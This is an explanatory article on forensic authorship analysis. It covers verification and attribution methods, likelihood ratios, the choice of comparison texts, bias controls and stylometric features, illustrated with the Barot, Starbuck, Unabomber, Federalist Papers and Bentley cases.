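# Forensic stylometry and authorship verification in the age of neural language models

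## What forensic authorship analysis does and the terms it uses

Forensic authorship analysis is the study of a text's language to help decide who wrote it, usually for a court, a police force or an institution. Many of its methods come from stylometry, the measurement of writing style. The texts are mostly everyday ones, such as threatening letters, wills, suicide notes, emails and student essays. Analysts study the wording and leave handwriting, ink and paper to other examiners. Neural networks have changed this work because analysts now use them to compare texts and anyone can use them to write one.

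A London case shows a typical authorship problem. On 12 August 2004 the Metropolitan Police's antiterrorism branch phoned Tim Grant, a linguist who had just received his doctorate. Officers were holding a suspect, Dhiren Barot, and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he had written a particular document of about thirty pages. They had a few of Barot's other writings for comparison. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) tells the story partly as a warning, because he now thinks he had compromised the analysis before it began.

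### Verification, attribution and profiling

Analysts call the disputed document the questioned text (Q) and the suspect's undisputed writings the known texts (K). The police wanted to know whether one particular man wrote Q, which is a task for authorship verification. If they had arrested four men and been sure that one of them wrote it, they would have needed authorship attribution, which picks the likeliest author from several candidates. With no suspect, they could only have used profiling, which infers traits of the writer such as age, region or native language.

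Attribution among a few candidates is easier than verification because the analyst only has to find the closest match. But if the real author is not among the candidates, the method still selects one of them, so the police are responsible for the claim that the list is complete. In verification, the analyst has no candidates to rank and must judge whether Q and K are close enough, and Grant points out that no principled threshold exists for this. Verification is hardest with a single Q and a single K, because one text then has to represent everything the person writes. Analysts can compare Q and K with texts by other people, called a reference population, to see how common the similarities are.

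The tasks are still related, because any attribution problem breaks down into a series of verifications, one for each candidate, as Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) note in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*. The terms also vary, which matters when reading expert reports. For example, Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues (2024), in *Stylometry and forensic science*, use "attribution" for the whole field and "identification" for the search for an unknown author.

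Attribution can also start from a very large pool of possible authors. Grant describes an experiment by Kredens and colleagues on forum posts by 114,000 authors. Their search placed other posts by the same writer among the top thirty results 47.9 per cent of the time when it started from one anonymous post, and 89.7 per cent of the time when it started from fifty posts. With 588,000 authors, the figures fell to 19.2 and 45.1 per cent. A list of thirty may give an investigator a useful lead, but it falls far short of evidence that one named person wrote the text.

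The Unabomber investigation in the United States used profiling first and then comparison. Between 1978 and 1995 an unknown person posted bombs, mostly to people at universities and airlines, and then sent the press a 35,000-word manifesto. The linguist Roger Shuy inferred from the text that the writer was a native English speaker between forty and sixty who was raised around Chicago and had read the *Chicago Tribune*. Grant calls this profile remarkably accurate. Theodore Kaczynski's family later recognised his themes and style and handed over letters, which gave the FBI known texts to compare with the manifesto. The affidavit that secured a warrant to search his cabin included more than six hundred points of comparison.

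Profiles are usually less reliable than that success suggests. Analysts try to identify a writer's native language by looking for traces of, say, Arabic or French in their English, but many people grow up with several languages and have no single native one. Bamman and colleagues, whose 2014 study Grant discusses, found words that distinguished men from women on Twitter, then found that the same words picked out women whose followers were mostly men. People adapt their style to their audience, so a profile describes the style someone used, and inferring the person's sex or origin from it is a further step. Most jurisdictions keep profiles out of court and treat them as intelligence for investigators.

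### Idiolect, and why style is not DNA

Comparing Q with K only makes sense if individuals have their own language habits, which linguists call idiolects. Bloch introduced the term in 1948 to mean "everything that he could say in a given language", as quoted by Ulrike Tabbert. Coulthard's *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness* (2004) gave the idea its standard forensic form, that every native speaker has a distinct version of the language, which shows in distinctive choices. An idiolect grows out of a person's history of using language and stays fairly stable across topics, according to *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which argues that individual AI writing tools have idiolects too.

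The best explanation of why people differ in this way comes from research on memory. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, sets out the evidence that people build sentences partly from ready-made sequences, rather than one word at a time. By one estimate, about 55 per cent of the choices in a text are prefabricated. When people repeat a sequence often enough, they remember it as a single unit and produce it without thinking. Because everyone has read, heard and written different things, each person has a somewhat different stock of these sequences. For example, one academic habitually writes "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that".

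There is good evidence that people reuse such patterns. Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, studied 63,369 emails by 176 authors from the energy company Enron. Wright later found that only one author in that collection used "please review and let's discuss", although colleagues often made the same request in slightly different words. Other researchers have found personal word combinations in the speech of Tony Blair and of White House press secretaries, who had nearly identical jobs.

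A combination of words or phrases can be evidence of authorship even when each one is ordinary. In the Unabomber case, a defence linguist objected to twelve shared items, including "clearly", "moreover" and "in practice", because anyone might use them. The FBI searched the web and found about three million documents with at least one of the twelve but only 69 with all of them, every one a copy of the manifesto. The result is striking, but it somewhat overstates the method's strength, since a text of 35,000 words is far more likely to contain all twelve than an ordinary web page is.

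Coulthard also showed how quickly a string of words becomes rare as it gets longer. A Google search for "I asked her if I could" gave 7,770 results, and adding the word "carry" cut them to seven. A long identical string in two texts suggests that one was copied from the other, because even the same person rarely phrases something the same way twice. It does not show that the string is anyone's habit.

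Style is not a fingerprint, and Coulthard himself calls that metaphor unhelpful. A fingerprint contains all the information needed for identification, while any sample of writing shows only a small part of an idiolect. The samples are also short; the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words. Researchers have tried thousands of features and, as Nini reports, have never found one that stays constant for an author across time and genre. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific individual consistently and with high certainty. The forensic linguist Carole Chaski told Visual Thesaurus that even a high rate of correct identifications does not mean that each person leaves a unique mark.

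How distinctive a writer's habits must be depends on the case. Grant separates distinctiveness across a whole population, which Coulthard's definition implies, from distinctiveness between two particular people. If only two people could have sent a message, it is enough that those two write differently. In a verification where the possible authors are not limited to a known group, the analyst needs to know how rare the shared habits are, and some people are more distinctive than others. A habit must also be consistent to be useful. *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021) attributes the success of machine-learning methods to their emphasis on differences between authors over each author's consistency.

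### Close reading and counting

Two traditions of analysis developed from the study of these habits. In the stylistic tradition, a linguist reads Q and K closely and picks out the choices that stand out, so the features vary from case to case. In the stylometric tradition, the analyst chooses features in advance, typically many small habits such as how often a writer uses "the" or "of", and tests them on texts whose authors are known.

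The earliest methods counted features of a text, beginning with word length, which Augustus de Morgan proposed as a mark of authorship in 1851. By 1901 Thomas Mendenhall had applied it to the plays attributed to Shakespeare. Udny Yule found in 1938 that sentence length was an unstable marker. The breakthrough was Mosteller and Wallace's 1963 study of the disputed *Federalist Papers*, which relied on function words, the grammatical words that depend little on topic.

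Forensic work grew out of the wrongful conviction of Timothy Evans, who was hanged in 1950 for murdering his daughter. In 1968 the linguist Jan Svartvik published an analysis showing that the incriminating parts of Evans's police statements had a different grammar from the rest. Coulthard later did similar work on Derek Bentley's confession, using a corpus of 1.5 million words of spoken English to show that "I then", which appeared in the confession, was typical of police officers, while most people said "then I". Both men combined close reading with counting, so the two traditions have never been entirely separate.

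A technique called CUSUM, which A. Q. Morton promoted in 1991, did lasting harm to forensic authorship analysis. It plotted two running measures of a text, usually sentence length and the number of two- and three-letter words, and a divergence between the lines was supposed to reveal a second author. CUSUM helped persuade the Court of Appeal in London that one conviction was unsafe. Five academic studies then discredited it between 1992 and 1994. By 1998 the Crown Prosecution Service was telling prosecutors to reject all linguistic evidence of authorship, and it did not narrow that guidance to CUSUM until it was preparing the case against Barot.

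Since 2007, the yearly PAN competitions have let researchers compare methods on the same data. Neural networks won the verification task in 2015 and 2020. However, Nini and colleagues report that their method, which uses simple counts of grammatical patterns, outperformed several neural networks in tests on twelve datasets.

Each tradition partly makes up for a weakness in the other. A linguist can show a jury the choices that texts share, but two linguists may pick different ones, and one who knows what the police hope to find may notice similarities more readily than differences. Counts can be repeated and tested, but they can be hard to explain. For example, the four characters "f th" occur both in "of the", which reflects grammar, and in "grief therapy", which reflects subject matter.

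### Language models and embeddings

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. The simplest kind is a table of counts. Suppose a suspect's emails contain "it is" a hundred times, followed by "known" thirty times and by "well" twice. The model then gives "known" a probability of 30 per cent after "it is", and "well" 2 per cent. Another writer's table might have the figures reversed. An analyst can build one model from K and others from the reference population, and see which gives Q the highest probability. Nini and colleagues do essentially this, with a hundred comparison models.

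A neural language model replaces the table with a network of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the network predicts the next word well. Because similar contexts share the same numbers, the network can give sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in its training text, whereas a plain table would give them zero. A large language model is a very big network of this kind, trained on an enormous amount of text and able to write at length.

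Networks can also turn a whole text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions, where similar texts lie close together. What counts as similar depends on the training. Many embeddings place texts on the same subject near each other, whereas an authorship network learns from texts with known authors to place one person's writings near each other and other people's further away. Nini notes, however, that the PAN organisers found neural verifiers still using topic.

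### Accuracy, false positive rate and AUC

Most verification tools produce a score, and the user sets a threshold above which the tool reports "same author". In an invented test of ten pairs of texts, the five pairs that share an author score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five by different authors score 0.65, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

With a threshold of 0.5, the tool correctly classifies four of the five same-author pairs and four of the five different-author pairs. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 80 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of different-author pairs that it wrongly reports as same-author, is one in five, or 20 per cent. If the threshold is raised to 0.68, the tool identifies only three of the same-author pairs but produces no false positives. Accuracy is still 80 per cent, but the false positive rate drops to zero, which matters greatly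 to a defendant because a false positive could wrongly link them to a text.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so it does not depend on the threshold. Here there are 25 ways to match a same-author pair with a different-author pair, and the same-author pair scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

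All three figures can mislead. If 95 of 100 test pairs have different authors, a tool that always answers "different" is 95 per cent accurate but useless. A good AUC does not show that the user chose a sensible threshold. Zero errors in five different-author pairs proves little, since a tool with a 45 per cent false positive rate would pass that test about one time in twenty. This is why a 2016 report by US presidential science advisers asked for false positive rates from properly designed studies by several groups before anyone calls a forensic comparison method valid.

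### The steps of an examination

The analyst first decides which task the case poses, who the candidates are, and which texts can fairly serve as K and as the reference population. The analyst then measures the chosen features, compares Q with K and with the other writers, and assesses the strength of the result. Forensic scientists increasingly express that strength as a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the candidate wrote Q than if someone else did. The analyst also has to check for disguise, including imitation and the use of AI to write or rewrite the text, before reporting the findings. In the Barot case, Grant's team had no set procedure for choosing features and had not formally validated its method, and it examined how rare those features were only after the first analysis.

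## Framing the question and choosing the texts to compare

Before measuring anything, an examiner has to decide what question to answer, who else could have written Q, and which other writings make a fair comparison. A bad choice at this stage can produce a confident wrong answer even if the measurements are good. Grant's team made most of these choices in a hurry in the Barot case. Grant now recommends that someone work through a fixed set of questions before accepting a case.

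### Two competing hypotheses

The analyst frames the question as two hypotheses that cannot both be true. Usually, the prosecution hypothesis is that the candidate wrote Q, and the defence hypothesis is that the candidate did not (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026, *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*). The analyst then considers how probable the features of Q would be under each.

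Suppose Q and K both contain the spelling "definately". The match is unsurprising if the candidate wrote Q, but it is also not very surprising if someone else did, because many people make this mistake. A rarer shared habit would distinguish the two hypotheses much better. Q may also differ from both K and everyone else's writing, perhaps because it is an unusual kind of document. Its features are then improbable under both hypotheses and are weak evidence for either, and an analyst who looked only at the distance between Q and K would wrongly clear the candidate.

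The defence hypothesis also needs a definition of "someone else". If Q is an anonymous letter about a quarrel inside a firm, the alternative author may be any of forty employees, but if it is a post on a public forum, it could be almost anyone who writes English. A writing habit can be rare among the public and common in the firm, so the same similarity can be strong evidence for the forum post and weak evidence for the letter.

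Both hypotheses normally assume that one person wrote Q. Grant thinks this is reasonable for a sexually explicit message and less so for a commercial extortion letter or a defamatory blog post. Different people may supply the source material, word the sentences, edit them and sign the result. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay former owners of the oil company Yukos 50 billion dollars. Russia contested the award, partly on the basis of an analysis in which Chaski concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of the award's sections. Coulthard and Grant objected that she had assumed a single author for each section of a jointly drafted judgment. In 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal largely agreed with them and reinstated the award, which a lower court had overturned. It added that the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the assistant's drafts, so even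 a correct attribution would not have decided the legal point.

The purpose of the analysis also matters. Clarke and Grant (2024) point out in *Impostors tending towards the wild* that police may want one to narrow a search, support a warrant or serve as evidence at trial, and that each stage has its own pressures.

### Closed and open lists of candidates

A list of candidates is closed if evidence from outside the texts shows that someone on it must have written Q. For example, only three people may have had the key to the room where someone left a note. Otherwise the list is open. The linguist rarely has such evidence, so Grant suggests a conditional opinion that, among these authors, the evidence is stronger for A than for any of the others.

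A closed-set method always picks one of the listed candidates, even when the true author is not among them, so it can be wrong far more often than its published accuracy suggests. Suppose a method picks the right author 95 times in 100 when that author is on the list, and the author is missing from the list in a fifth of real cases. The method will then be right in 76 cases out of 100 and pick the wrong person in the other 24. Tests of closed-set methods miss these extra errors because they always include the true author.

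If the real author is not among the suspects but shares a trade or a home town with one of them, that suspect may come out well ahead of the rest. A wide gap between A and B shows only that A's writing is closer to Q than B's is, and someone else may have written Q.

One safeguard is to treat the case as open and add outsiders to the comparison. Clarke did this in the case of Nikolaos Karvounakis, whom a court sentenced in 2022 under the UK's Terrorism Act. ExpertFile's *How authorship language helped catch a domestic terrorist* compares her technique to a police line-up and reports that an anonymous blog post was closest to Karvounakis's known writings. Standing out from a line-up of outsiders is stronger evidence against a suspect than standing out from two other suspects, provided that the outsiders write the same sort of text.

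### Choosing the known texts

The analyst needs proof, independent of style, that the candidate wrote K. Owning the account or the phone is not enough. Grant, in *TXT 4N6*, describes how Christopher Birks sent messages from his wife Amanda's phone in 2009 to disguise when and how she had died. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, list similar deceptions after the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005. If an analyst had assumed that Amanda Birks wrote everything on her phone, her K would have contained her husband's messages, and the disputed ones would have matched it. Texts that predate the dispute or that both sides accept are safer, but an assistant may still have written a manager's emails, or an AI tool may have worded a candidate's letters.

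The amount of text matters because an analyst has to assume that K represents how the candidate writes. Grant calls this assumption necessary but without foundation, and says that more texts and more varied texts strengthen it. Research he cites suggests that standard methods struggle below about 500 words, although several hundred short messages can make up for their brevity. Small samples also create false differences. If someone writes "whilst" once in every 2,000 words on average, there is nearly a four in five chance that a 500-word K will not contain it. Finding the word in Q would then look like a sign of another author.

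Differences in date, genre, medium or topic between Q and K can make one person's writing look like the work of two people. A candidate may have dropped habits that were common in their letters ten years ago. A diary and a suicide note differ in style even when the same person wrote both, and a phone's autocorrect hides spelling errors that appear in the writer's handwritten texts. The opposite error, treating two people's writing as one person's, can occur when Q and K share a condition that the reference texts lack. Two tenants who complain to the same landlord will both write formally about boilers and deposits, so their letters will seem similar when the reference texts are holiday blogs.

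Analysts can reduce the effect of topic with content masking, which replaces topic words with neutral symbols, but the grammatical words that remain still vary with genre. Grant also doubts that people have a pure personal style beneath the genre, because they choose their style to suit the audience. It is therefore better to find K texts of the same kind as Q than to correct for the difference afterwards. If the analyst must compare different kinds of text, a check within K helps. For example, a method that cannot match the candidate's emails with the candidate's own letters cannot be trusted to compare an email with a disputed letter.

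### Choosing the reference population

The reference population has to resemble the people the defence hypothesis describes, and its texts have to be written under conditions like those of Q. Suppose Q is an email that opens with "Hi", as all the candidate's emails do. If 60 per cent of other people's emails also open that way, the greeting is less than twice as probable from the candidate as from someone else. But if the analyst uses blog posts as the reference, and only 3 per cent of them open with "Hi", the greeting will seem 33 times as probable.

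In 2001, Grant and Baker described a dilemma in choosing comparison texts. A narrow collection of similar writers gives a hard test, but its results may not hold for other writers. A wide collection makes authors easy to tell apart for the wrong reasons. Word length may separate Dickens from Shakespeare, for example, but that doesn't help distinguish two office colleagues. Grant's answer is to use both, first a general collection to test whether the features distinguish authors at all, and then texts from the case, in the relevant genre, to test whether they distinguish the authors in question.

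Threats are particularly hard to match. Few people write them and those who do seldom sign them, so comparable texts may be rare or inaccessible, as Barlow and colleagues note. Matching the writers' dialect as well may leave too few texts to work with. Almost nobody who writes a suicide note has written one before, so K will almost never contain one, and collections of other people's notes may differ from the one in question in date, age group and circumstances. Analysts usually have to settle for similar texts, such as angry letters of complaint or emotional letters to relatives.

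Nobody has defined how similar the texts must be. Barlow and colleagues say that this leaves the choice to the expert, and an opposing expert can attack it. Calibration, which adjusts a method's scores to realistic strengths, has the same problem because it needs matching texts of its own. The analyst can at least repeat the comparison with another defensible population and report whether the result holds.

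### Cleaning the texts

Raw emails contain text that the sender did not write, such as quoted replies, forwarded articles and automatic disclaimers. If this text stays in, K contains other people's language, and a signature repeated in two hundred emails can outweigh everything else. There is no standard procedure for cleaning emails, but the steps Barlow and colleagues took show what the work involves.

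In the Enron collection, the researchers deleted any email that shared a run of ten or more tokens (words or punctuation marks) with another email. This catches most quoted and forwarded passages. They also dropped authors with very little text and trimmed the text of those with a lot.

Their Avocado collection has 64,858 emails from forty accounts at a defunct technology company. They excluded accounts that no human operated, stripped greetings and signatures, replaced email addresses with a placeholder, and deleted web links. They discarded emails shorter than three tokens or longer than a thousand. To find near-duplicates, they cut each email into overlapping runs of ten tokens, used a fast approximate search for pairs with runs in common, and removed any pair that overlapped at all. With their settings, though, the search should flag nearly every pair that shares half its runs, but only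 about one in thirteen pairs that share a tenth.

In a study of 576,602 tweets by sixty people, researchers removed duplicates, retweets and automated accounts, and replaced links and user names with placeholders. They also deleted emojis and any punctuation at the start of a tweet, cut long runs of the same punctuation mark to three, and standardized stretched words such as "sooooo".

Some of these steps remove evidence of style. A linguist reading closely would want to see emojis, greetings and stretched words, so an examiner should keep an untouched copy of every text. Careless cleaning can also introduce false patterns. Many devices type a curly apostrophe, which is outside the basic character set called ASCII, so a script that deletes all non-ASCII characters turns "don't" into "dont". If only the K texts came from such a device, the candidate would appear to leave out apostrophes. Someone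 has to check a sample of the cleaned texts against the originals.

### Contextual bias

Contextual bias is the effect of background information on an expert's judgement. One form is confirmation bias, in which the background leads the expert to expect a result and then to find it. Grant describes a 2006 study by Dror and colleagues, who gave fingerprint examiners prints the examiners had already judged in real cases. When a misleading story came with the prints, the examiners contradicted their earlier judgement in two thirds of cases. Later work found similar effects in DNA interpretation.

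A fingerprint laboratory can keep the details of a case from its examiners, but an authorship analyst often learns them from the texts, because a ransom note, for example, describes the crime. Grant adds that experts want to help, especially after a brutal crime. Computers do not remove the risk of bias, since somebody still selects the texts, features and settings, and may keep whichever choices give the expected answer.

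Grant's remedy is to divide the work between two people. A case manager deals with the police or lawyers, judges whether the texts are sufficient and collects the reference texts. A case analyst makes the comparison, preferably without knowing which side has asked for it. In a case with a few candidates, the manager hands over the K texts first, because they usually contain less information about the crime, and the analyst lists the features that separate the writers. Nobody may change the list after that. If there is enough material, the manager holds back some K texts and tests whether the analyst can attribute them correctly. The analyst sees Q only after these steps.

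Grant has worked about twenty cases in this way. He does not present this experience as a trial comparing error rates, but the logic is sound. He had been involved in the Karvounakis case for more than two years, so he brought in Clarke as an independent analyst. The drawback is that a linguist can no longer work alone.

### The Starbuck case

Grant and a fellow linguist, Jack Grieve, separated their roles in this way in a murder case from Nottingham. Jamie Starbuck married Debbie Starbuck in April 2010 and killed her just over a week later. According to Capital FM's *Nottingham Man Admits Killing New Wife*, he flew to Amsterdam on 25 May and travelled for 31 months, spending £70,000 of her money and pretending that she was with him. The NZ Herald reported that he emailed her family updates from her own account, as if she were enjoying the trip.

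The linguists had to determine whether Jamie or Debbie had written the disputed emails. They had undisputed emails by both, so the known and disputed texts were in the same medium. Because they were choosing between two people, they needed only habits that distinguished one from the other.

In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) explain that Grieve carried out the analysis and that they restricted the flow of texts to him, which they consider one of the more effective parts of their strategy against bias. Grant wrote the expert report, which explained the method and credited Grieve's role. Both accept that such measures reduce unconscious bias but may never remove it.

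Semicolons were pivotal in the case, as Roemling and Grieve (2024) recount in *Forensic Authorship Analysis*. Jamie used few of them in his own emails, while Debbie used many. The disputed emails had even more than Debbie's, which at first suggested that she had written them. But their writer used semicolons in the same grammatical way as Jamie. The linguists concluded that he had noticed how often his wife used semicolons and had overdone the imitation, without noticing where in a sentence she put them.

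A simple count could have supported the wrong person here. Barlow and colleagues use the case to illustrate a weakness of their method's uncorrected scores, which rise each time an impersonator repeats a copied habit. The case also shows a difficulty with locking the feature list. Roemling and Grieve write that the grammatical pattern emerged on "further examination", so it may not have been on the analyst's original list. An analyst who adds a feature after seeing Q may be uncovering a disguise or fitting the evidence to a theory, so the report should state when the analyst added each feature.

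Starbuck pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the linguistic evidence. Nottingham Crown Court jailed him in May 2013, according to *Killer* (2013) by the solicitors' association LCCSA, and Capital FM gives the sentence as life with a minimum of thirty years. His plea supports the linguists' conclusion, but one correct answer cannot show how often the method would be wrong.

### Signs that the texts cannot answer the question

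Grant worries that he would now turn down a case like Barot's as too uncertain, and he counts that as a loss, because an imperfect analysis may still help a court. Sometimes the examiner can ask for more texts or for a narrower question. If that fails, any of these signs is a reason to decline:

- Only the style of the K texts, or the name on an account, suggests that the candidate wrote them.
- The police want an answer from a fixed list of suspects but cannot explain what rules out everyone else.
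- Several people probably drafted or edited Q, and nobody can say which parts are whose.
- Q is very short, and the K texts show no habit that could be expected to appear in so few words.
- K is a single text, or a handful written on one occasion to one reader.
- Q and K differ in genre, medium or date, and the method fails to match the candidate's own texts across the same gap.
- Q and K share a subject or a format that none of the available reference texts share.
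- The reference writers differ from the plausible authors in dialect, age or occupation, so the analyst cannot tell how common a shared habit is.
- The result reverses when the analyst changes to another reasonable reference population or cleaning procedure.
- The only available analyst already knows whom the police suspect and what the other evidence is, and has read Q before choosing any features.

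## Choosing which features of the writing to measure

Once the examiner has Q, K and suitable reference texts, they must decide what to count in them. Researchers have proposed more than a thousand markers of style, and Cammarota and colleagues found no agreement about which is best. An ideal feature would stay steady across one person's writing, differ from person to person, occur often enough to count, and stay the same whatever the subject. Wang (2023) reviewed the main families of features in *Authorship identification under domain shift* and concluded that none meets all these conditions.

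### Function words

The analyst counts how often each function word occurs per thousand words of text. Every text contains function words, and writers pay little attention to how often they use "of" or "by". Even a short list can be informative. Wang describes an experiment by Baayen and colleagues in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on set topics. Using sixty function words, the researchers correctly identified which of two students had written a text in 81.5 per cent of cases.

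The counts need a fair amount of text to become stable, and they vary with the kind of writing. For example, diary blogs have more first-person words than blogs that comment on other people's material. Herring and Paolillo showed in 2006 that this difference between kinds of blog explained apparent differences between men and women. A plain count also lumps together different uses of the same word, such as the "to" of "to write" and the "to" of "to London", although a writer's habits may differ between the two.

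### The Federalist Papers

The best-known study of function words concerns 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Twelve were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) compared these twelve with 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, some from outside the series.

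Hamilton and Madison wrote very similar prose. Their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively, so sentence length could not distinguish them. Topic words could mislead because their frequency depended on the subject. In both men's papers, the rate of "war" ranged from zero to more than fourteen per thousand words.

The best single word for distinguishing Hamilton from Madison was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. An essay of 2,000 words should therefore contain about six if Hamilton wrote it, and most such essays by Madison should contain none. If words fell at random at these rates, an essay of that length without "upon" would be about 290 times more probable from Madison than from Hamilton. Writers use words in clusters, so Mosteller and Wallace preferred a more cautious model, which gives smaller ratios.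 Shorter texts provide weaker evidence. Even at Hamilton's rate, a 250-word threat would lack "upon" nearly half the time.

Most words separate the two men much less well, but their evidence adds up. Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with an imaginary essay of 2,000 words and simplified rates for three words:

| Word | Hamilton's rate per 1,000 words | Madison's rate per 1,000 words | Times in the essay | Times more probable if Madison wrote it |
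|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4 | 9.7 |
| an | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.7 |
| because | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.9 |

The absence of "because" slightly favours Hamilton. Multiplying the last column gives about 24, so the essay's use of the three words is about 24 times more probable if Madison wrote it than if Hamilton did. In the same way, ten words that each favour Madison by two to one would together favour him by about a thousand to one. But multiplying is valid only if the words vary independently. If a writer who uses "the" a lot also tends to use "of" a lot, the two words partly repeat the same evidence. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that this overlap had inflated the logarithm of their odds by about 9 per cent.

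For the real essays they used thirty words. Eight very common ones (to, this, there, on, of, by, an and also) together gave stronger evidence than "upon" did. The analysis favored Madison as the author of all twelve disputed essays. Even after they reduced the odds to be cautious, the lowest were 80 to 1 for No. 55 and 800 to 1 for No. 56.

Time magazine reported the result and asked what would follow if Hamilton had written the essays and Madison had edited them, crossing out "upon" wherever he found it. Mosteller and Wallace had considered this and reasoned that Madison would have had to adjust the use of all thirty words to match his own habits, which would have meant rewriting most of the text. They still thought that odds of thousands to one might be too extreme, given the possibility of blunders and unforeseen events.

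Editing could change the odds considerably. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained one "upon" that a later edition dropped, and restoring it cut the odds for Madison about sixteenfold, though they remained in the millions to one. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* raises wider doubts about editors' changes and about the outside papers used for comparison. A University of Virginia thesis, *The Federalist*, weighed the counts together with historical and philosophical arguments and credited six of the essays to both men. The word counts show that the disputed essays are much more like Madison's writing than Hamilton's, but they are weaker evidence against joint authorship because the main calculation compared only sole authorship by Madison with sole authorship by Hamilton.

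### Runs of characters and words

A character n-gram is any run of n characters, including spaces and punctuation. The word "theatre" contains five runs of three: "the", "hea", "eat", "atr" and "tre". The run "tre" reflects British spelling, and "the" adds to the count for the most common word in English. Character n-grams capture many features of writing, including word endings, spelling, punctuation and grammar. A typing error changes only a few of them, and Cammarota and colleagues note that writers trying to disguise their style find it harder to change habits at this level than to change their words. When Grieve compared 39 kinds of marker in 2007, runs of two and three characters did best.

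The weakness of character n-grams is that the analyst can't easily tell what they measure. Someone who writes a lot about the theatre will have an unusually high count of the sequence "the", which has nothing to do with how that person uses the article.

Word n-grams capture word order, so they can distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", which contain the same words. Longer sequences are more distinctive but rarer, so a writer's habitual phrase may not appear in a short questioned document.

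In an experiment by Barlow and Nini, which Wang also reports, eighteen people summarised the same text twice, thirty days apart. Each person's two summaries shared at least one run of seven to nine characters that appeared in nobody else's. But the researchers could identify those runs only by looking at both summaries. An examiner with a single K would not know which of its hundreds of runs the writer would repeat. Barlow and Nini concluded that individuality lies in a combination of many grammatical constructions, and that isolated phrases are a poor guide to it.

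### Grammar, punctuation and spelling

To measure syntax, software labels each word with its part of speech, such as noun or preposition, and the analyst counts sequences of labels. One writer may put adjectives before nouns more often than another, whatever the subject. The software makes mistakes, especially with slang and misspellings, and each language needs its own version. The labels also omit detail. Nini and colleagues point out that "of" behaves very differently from other English prepositions, so labeling them all "preposition" hides habits that might distinguish writers.

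Punctuation marks are few and occur in nearly every text. When Baayen and colleagues used fifty function words and eight punctuation marks, their success rate with the Dutch students rose to 88.1 per cent. Punctuation may also remain useful when the subject changes. In 2015, Sapkota and colleagues sorted three-character runs into ten types. Runs with a punctuation mark in the middle were the least useful for identifying authors in a collection where the subject matter stayed the same, and the most useful in one where it changed. Punctuation works best on unedited texts, since a copy editor or a phone can change what the writer typed. The Starbuck emails showed that an impersonator can also copy a writer's punctuation, at least roughly.

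Unusual spellings can be striking evidence because few people share them, but they rarely appear. A writer may misspell only one word in a whole letter, and autocorrect may remove even that.

### Vocabulary richness and length

Vocabulary richness measures how varied a writer's words are. The simplest version divides the number of different words by the total, but that figure falls as a text gets longer, because words start to repeat. Yule proposed a measure called K in 1944 (no relation to the known texts):

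K = 10,000 × (S − N) / N²

N is the number of words in the text. To get S, the analyst counts how often each different word occurs, squares each count and adds up the squares. In "the cat saw the dog", "the" occurs twice and three other words occur once, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and N is 5. K is then 10,000 × (7 − 5) / 5², or 800. Five words are far too few for a real measurement, but the example shows how repetition raises K.

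A single vocabulary richness score discards nearly everything that makes a writer recognisable. Two people can easily have the same score, and it also changes with topic. Cammarota and colleagues cite a view that richness is of limited use for authorship analysis and more helpful for distinguishing human from machine writing.

Average word length and sentence length have similar faults. Writers can control sentence length deliberately, and it isn't always clear where a sentence ends in a chat message. Mikros and Argiri studied two Greek journalists and found that the one with the longer sentences on culture had the shorter sentences on politics. An analyst with only their culture articles would have expected the opposite in their politics articles.

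### The Bentley statement

For any feature, the analyst has to know how common it is in other people's language. Coulthard's work on Derek Bentley's confession shows how to find this out. In November 1952, police caught Bentley on the roof of a London warehouse, and some time later his companion, Chris Craig, shot an officer dead. Britain hanged Bentley for the murder. Three officers had sworn that he dictated his statement without being questioned. Bentley said that parts of it were his answers to police questions, and that the officers had written them up as a continuous story.

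In *… and then …*, Coulthard noticed that the statement often uses "then" to mean "next". This might mean little, since anyone describing a sequence of events needs such words, so he compared the statement with texts by ordinary witnesses, texts by police officers, and a large collection of spoken English.

| Texts | Size in words | "then" | "I then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley's statement | 588 | once in 53 words | once in 194 words |
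| Three police officers' statements | about 2,270 | once in 78 words | nine times in one 980-word statement |
| Three ordinary witnesses' statements | about 930 | once in all | never |
| Corpus of Spoken English | 1.5 million | once in 500 words | once in 165,000 words |

The position of "then" is even more informative than its frequency. In the spoken corpus, "then I" was ten times as common as "I then". In Bentley's statement, "then" mostly follows the subject, as in "Chris then jumped over". In his court evidence, Bentley used "then" twice, both times in the usual place at the start of the clause.

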